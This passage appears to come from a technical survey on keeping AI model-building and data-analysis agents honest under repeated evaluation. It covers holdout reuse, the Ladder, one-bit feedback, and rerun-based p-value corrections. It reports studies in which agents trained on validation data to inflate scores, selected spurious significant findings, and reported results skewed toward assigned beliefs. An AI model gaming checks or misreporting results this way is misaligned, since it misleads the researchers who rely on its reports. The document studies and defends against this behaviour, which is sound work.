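The revision, selection and verdict sets usually come from the same source, so even perfect secrecy cannot reveal a fault that doesn't affect predictions on data from that source. The misleading model from the earlier example, which predicts recovery y as (z − x)/2 from satisfaction z and treatment x, would score best on all three sets even though the treatment has no effect on recovery.

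Suppose the hospital now raises every satisfaction score by 2, say by offering free parking. The model predicts that recovery will improve by 1 on average, but recovery stays the same. With 25 patients, the prediction would be off by about seven standard errors, so even a small experiment would reveal the error.

Giving everyone more of the treatment would not reveal the flaw if the model still receives the satisfaction scores, because the scores would rise with the treatment and the two changes would cancel in the formula. A useful experiment has to make a change for which the candidate models predict different results.

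*Model Discovery Agent* describes a system that looks for such experiments. It keeps a pool of candidate models and weights each by its approximate posterior probability. It then runs the experiment on which the weighted models' predictions differ most, and updates the weights. If the best model predicts the new result badly, or fits the accumulated data badly, the system prompts a language model for new candidates. The final score comes from experiments the system has not seen.

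This design also helps with used-up checks. Each new result can first test models that the system settled on before the result existed, and only then become data for the next revision. Keeping a pool of models also lets the system retain two explanations that fit equally well, whereas a keep-or-revert rule like AutoStan's discards one of them. The pool has a size limit, though, and the paper acknowledges that the system can drop a model that would have been useful later.

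One test used simulated enzyme reactions with seven adjustable inputs, including concentrations, temperature and acidity. The system started with three measurements and chose 22 more. It needed fewer measurements to reach a given accuracy than competing methods, including a language model that predicted the outcomes directly. In one run, poor predictions triggered a request for new candidate models at the fifteenth measurement, and one of them sharply reduced the error.

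Accurate predictions under new conditions did not guarantee the right law. After 15 measurements of one reaction, the system had found the true law multiplied by three factors that do not belong in it, but the error was small enough to pass the benchmark's threshold. For another reaction, it chose a law in which the rate levels off at high concentrations, although the true rate keeps rising. That law failed the threshold, while a competing method passed.

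The paper says that its held-out tests "do not establish causal identification". Different mechanisms can predict the same outcome for every experiment tried so far, so new conditions rule out only the explanations they test. All the paper's main results come from simulators, where an experiment costs little and harms nobody. The clinic cannot start an outbreak to test its admissions model. It would have to record the model's predictions in advance and wait for conditions to change, for example when a new season or vaccination campaign begins.

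## Limiting feedback and rerunning the agent

A builder that learns the result of a hidden check can adapt its next model to it, so the safest rule is to use each check only once. But this uses up data quickly, which is a problem when data are scarce. One way to relax the rule is to limit how much each result reveals about the hidden data. Another is to rerun the builder afterwards and measure how strongly its choices depended on the results.

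### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can do anything with the training data. To test an idea, the analyst submits a function that takes values between 0 and 1 for each observation, such as whether a model classifies it correctly. Thresholdout then works as follows:

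1. Compute the function's average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus a little random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

If the analyst isn't overfitting, each answer reveals only that the two averages are close. The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing one held-out observation barely changes the probability of any answer. An analyst who learns so little about individual observations cannot fit a model to the peculiarities of those observations. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set if the number of overfitted questions grows at most quadratically. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative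 that covers a wider class of hypotheses.

The guarantee requires far more data than is available for most statistical models. Suppose a builder asks twenty questions, is allowed to overfit once, and wants each held-out average to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. With the noise level in the main theorem, the easier of the two published conditions to meet requires about 140,000 held-out observations. Smaller samples may work in practice, but these conditions do not cover them.

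Dwork and colleagues also describe a second method, SparseValidate, which answers any yes-or-no question about the held-out data. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. After k answers there are at most 2^k sequences, and each leads to one next analysis. If any analysis fixed in advance has at most a probability β of giving a misleading result, the analysis actually chosen has at most a probability 2^k · β of doing so. This argument does not require scores to lie between 0 and 1, which matters because the log score can fall outside that range.

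### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. Their algorithm announces fewer scores:

1. Compute the submission's loss on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the last announced loss by more than a fixed step η, announce the new loss, rounded to a multiple of η.
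3. Otherwise, repeat the old announcement.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, the announced loss can fall only about 1/η times, so relatively few sequences of announcements are possible. After k submissions scored on n observations, the error in the announced best loss is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows with √k.

In a simulated attack, an ordinary leaderboard quickly became less accurate as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. The two methods ranked submissions from a real Kaggle competition nearly the same way, but those submissions showed little overfitting.

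The protection weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same should apply to someone who runs a builder many times against one hidden dataset and compares the results.

AutoStan's keep-or-revert rule resembles a Ladder with no minimum step and no rounding. In its run on 15 groups with straight lines, a step of 0.05 in the average score is close to the usual threshold of 4 in the total. With that step, the Ladder would have reported 1.80 for the starting model, 1.30 once each group had its own line, and no new score for the remaining changes. The agent would have had no reason to keep the heavy tails, the curves or the false bend, but also no reason to keep the correlation between intercepts and slopes, which belongs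 to the true process and raised the total score by only 0.1.

### One bit per model

Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback on each submitted model to a single bit, which indicated whether it beat the best one so far. Their agent, Claude Opus running in Claude Code, edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it. A run could include at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, counting the first submission as an improvement.

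These limits lead to a guarantee:

1. For a given set of training data and random seeds, the agent's next model depends only on the answers so far.
2. The j-th improvement can therefore follow at most Nⱼ sequences of answers, where Nⱼ is the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among 49 submissions. For the seventh improvement, this is about 14 million.
3. For a model fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, the probability that its average loss on n validation points is off by more than ε is at most 2 · exp(−2nε²).
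4. Adding up these probabilities over all sequences, and dividing a 5% error rate equally among the seven improvements, gives the margin

εⱼ = √( ln(2 · Nⱼ · 7 / 0.05) / (2n) )

Bertran and colleagues report the margins for 5,000 validation points. The others below follow from the same formula.

| Validation points | Margin at first improvement | Margin at seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±2.4 points | ±4.7 points |
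| 1,000 | ±5.3 points | ±10.5 points |
| 200 | ±11.9 points | ±23.5 points |
| 40 | ±26.5 points | ±52.5 points |

A tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on the study's five classification tasks, which had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. The actual gaps between validation accuracy and accuracy on untouched data were 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the limits on submissions and improvements before the run.

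The agent performed as well with one bit as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. The tasks included predicting incomes from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. This may be because most useful changes in these tasks had effects large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. But full scores did not cause visible overfitting either, so the one-bit rule provided a guarantee without fixing an observed problem.

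### Reproducing a result from a short summary

To explain the lack of overfitting, Bertran and colleagues tested whether the agent's successful strategies were simple. One agent searched using full validation scores, running for several hundred rounds on some tasks. A second agent read the first agent's records and summarised the best strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A third agent then trained its own model using only this summary, the training data and some starter code.

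The summary had little room to pass on any quirks of the validation set that the first agent might have exploited. In 38 of 41 cases, the third agent's validation result was no more than 5% worse than the original. The three failures were on two image classification tasks. Agents that received an empty summary performed only about as well as the first agent had in its first round, so the summaries carried useful information.

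This supports the idea that ordinary search finds strategies an expert could state in one line. But the theorem's guarantee covers only the model rebuilt from the summary, not the original model. The bound is also loose, with a margin of about 20 percentage points for a 32-token summary, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation points.

The 5% tolerance is also too coarse for the gains in AutoStan's runs. For an NLPD of 1.40, 5% is 0.07 per observation, or 14 in total over 200 test points. All the questionable changes in either synthetic run would fit within that margin. For continuous data, the size of the tolerance also depends on the units of measurement, because changing the units changes the NLPD.

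### Agents with direct access to the validation data

In a stress test, the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them their only objective was to maximise the validation score. For some tasks, the researchers also reduced the validation set or added wrong labels. For example, they cut the validation set for the image dataset CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images to 200, with 10% of the labels wrong.

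At 38 of the 102 points where the agents improved their best validation score, that score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. The agents had trained on the validation data, either by mixing them into the training set or using them for a final round of training. In all 38 cases, and in six of the other 64, agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation result. The summary test therefore detects severe overfitting well.

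The stress test shows what agents will do with direct access and strong pressure, but not which mattered more, because the researchers changed both at once. It also does not show whether the same instructions would cause overfitting if the agent saw only scores. File permissions would have prevented every exploit the researchers describe. Gradual adaptation to scores, the concern with AutoStan, is a different process. The ordinary runs showed no visible sign of it on validation sets of at least 5,000 points.

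### Small datasets and the log score

The bound is much less useful for a typical Bayesian model. With 200 validation points, the size of AutoStan's larger test sets, the margin is 12 to 23 percentage points on either side. With 40, the size of the whole peregrine dataset, the margin is wide enough to include almost any result. If the data come in groups, n is closer to the number of groups than to the number of observations.

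The log score also violates the assumption that losses lie between 0 and 1. A standard normal model gives an observation of 10 a log density of −51, so a single outlier among 200 points can lower the average by 0.25. An evaluator could limit each observation's log score to a range of ten nats, but that would make the margins ten times larger. For 200 points they would be 1.2 to 2.3 nats per observation, more than the 0.93 that AutoStan gained in its entire main case study. Limiting the score would also remove any further penalty for making a very unlikely observation even less likely.

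These margins apply to each model's score separately, while the order-statistics correction uses the differences between scores, which are less noisy. That correction is more useful for small datasets, but it is an estimate and not a guarantee.

The counting argument does apply to pass-or-fail checks. Suppose a builder submits models to a withheld check that returns only "fail" until a model passes, which ends the run. Every failure produces the same message, so the results don't help the builder choose its next model. If each wrong model has at most a 2% chance of passing, the chance that one passes within ten tries is at most 20%, even if the tries aren't independent. The earlier calculation, which assumed independence, allowed each wrong model a 2.2% chance for the same 20% total.

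More detailed answers remove the guarantee. If the evaluator reports which of four statistics failed, a failing model can receive any of 15 answers, and the first ten models could be any of about 41 billion. A real builder would write only a tiny fraction of these, so the worst case is far too pessimistic, but the theory doesn't rule it out.

The repair experiment by Xu and colleagues showed that a builder still needs detailed feedback. The limit therefore makes sense only for the hidden data, while the builder gets full diagnostics on the data it uses to revise the model. The limit also doesn't stop programs from inflating their own likelihood, because the evaluator would report that they had improved.

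### Significant findings in data without effects

Limiting feedback requires control over the agent while it works. If the agent has already seen all the data and chosen an analysis, the remaining option is to correct the result.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) first measured how much correction such results need. They simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two follow-ups. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and for a discussion of the finding's exploratory nature.

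| Agent | Reported a significant finding | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Significant reports whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% |

A test chosen in advance would be significant in about 5% of these datasets. Picking the best of 18 independent tests, one for each outcome and follow-up, would give a significant result in 60%, so the higher rates probably reflect a search through subgroups and control variables as well. Errors in the agents' code did not cause the higher rates, since in a related experiment the programs GPT-6-Luna wrote gave significant results in only 4.1% to 5.9% of fresh datasets without effects.

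The failure also occurred with real data. When the researchers shuffled or invented the treatments in data from three published economics studies, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

Most of the agents corrected for multiple tests somewhere in their reports, but none gave the corrected p-value as its main result. Their corrections were also unreliable, because the number of tests depended on the data. On a classic dataset about minimum wages and fast-food jobs, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and its correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsamples of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests.

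### Correcting the p-value by rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues avoid counting tests. They estimate how much likelier the agent is to choose its analysis when that analysis looks favourable. Suppose the p-value is uniformly distributed when there is no effect, so that P(p ≤ u) = u. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a p-value of at most u, among datasets for which the agent chooses this analysis, is

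P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) · P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen) = u · λ(u)

The multiplier λ(u) is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at most u, divided by the overall probability that the agent chooses it. Multiplying the reported p-value by λ gives a corrected p-value that is again uniform. If the agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value does not change.

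If an agent chooses an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value, the multiplier on the nominal level u is 2 − u. A nominal 5% test is then significant in 9.75% of the datasets for which the agent chooses it.

To estimate λ for a real agent, the researchers rerun it:

1. Draw random subsamples of the data without replacement, often a tenth of the original size.
2. Run the agent's saved analysis code on each one, and divide the subsamples into those with a p-value at or below the reported one and those with a higher p-value.
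3. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions.
4. Count how often the copies choose the original analysis in each group.

If a₁ is the share that choose it in the favourable group and a₀ the share in the other, and the reported p-value is u, then

λ = a₁ / (u · a₁ + (1 − u) · a₀)

In one application, the researchers told GPT-6-Luna that they worked with groups favouring more open immigration, and asked for the most compelling finding on immigration and public support for welfare. The data covered 154,921 people in 46 countries. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes, chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate" and reported p = 0.0123. Copies of the agent chose this analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. That gives a multiplier of λ = 2.42, which raises the p-value to 0.030, still below 0.05. The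 same multiplier would raise a p-value of 0.02 to 0.048.

The correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials and from 97% to 5.9% in the altered real studies. However, the corrected test missed more real effects than a test chosen in advance would. In the simulated trials, it detected one effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance, and a larger effect 88% of the time, compared with 99%.

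The method also takes a lot of computation, since the 5.1% figure required 640 reruns of the agent for every analysis. Even with that many reruns, the agent never chose the original analysis again in 19 of 99 datasets, so λ could not be estimated for them.

The multiplier λ varies between agents as well as tasks. On the minimum-wage data, it was 1.72 for GPT-6-Luna and 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which nearly always declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result. But Sonnet 5.5 reported a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials, so an agent's restraint on one task is weak evidence about its behaviour on another.

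### Agents with assigned beliefs

Researchers can also rerun an agent on the same data with different instructions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (July 2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents opposing beliefs on four scientific questions and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one.

On immigration and welfare, agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report negative effects, while those with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report positive ones. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The agents' beliefs influenced both which models they tried and which one they reported. Even so, 86% of the reports on the four questions passed another AI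 system's review of their methods.

Those agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with that model and found a similar gap, but no agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. GPT-6-Luna still selected significant results when asked for a compelling result.

Miao and colleagues measure how unusual a result is among all the analyses that agents with different beliefs tried on the same data. GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding was unremarkable by this measure, with a value of 0.23, where small values indicate an extreme result. The rerun correction still detected selection because it instead tests whether the agent would have chosen the same analysis if the data had come out differently.

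### Whether posterior predictive p-values qualify

The rerun correction assumes that the user set the instructions without looking at the data. Its other assumptions are harder to meet in Bayesian model building.

| Assumption | In Bayesian model building |
|---|---|
| The data consist of independent units from one distribution | Fails for time series, such as the clinic's daily counts; grouped data require sampling whole groups |
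| The agent describes its analysis accurately and recognises a match | Harder, because two programs can state the same model in different coordinates |
| The p-value is uniform in large samples when the hypothesis is true | Fails for ordinary posterior predictive p-values; roughly true for many holdout p-values |
| Selection is at least as strong on subsamples as on the full data | Doubtful for small datasets, where a subsample may contain only a few observations |
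| The agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often | Doubtful when the builder can vary every prior and distribution |

The third assumption fails badly for the normal model with an unknown mean. This model's p-value for the mean is always one half, so no subsample can have a higher p-value than the original. The second group is therefore empty, and the researcher cannot compute the correction.

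A holdout p-value can satisfy the assumption, but a builder selects in the opposite direction. An agent looking for a finding wants a small p-value, whereas a builder looking for an acceptable model wants to avoid one. Suppose the builder keeps a model only if its one-sided holdout p-value is above 0.05. The same derivation then gives a corrected p-value of

(p − 0.05) / 0.95

The correction lowers a barely passing p-value of 0.06 to 0.011, which is a reason to doubt the model. But it lowers a p-value of 0.5 only to 0.47, so it does little to catch a model that the agent has already revised to match the statistic.

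The experiment on data without effects is easier to adapt than the correction. A researcher can simulate many datasets from a simple model, run the builder on each, and count how often the final program contains features that the simple model lacks. Dürr's synthetic runs did this once for each of two designs, which is too few to estimate a rate. With real data, the researcher can shuffle one column instead. For the radon data, the researcher could shuffle the uranium readings and count how often AgentBayes still includes them in its final model.
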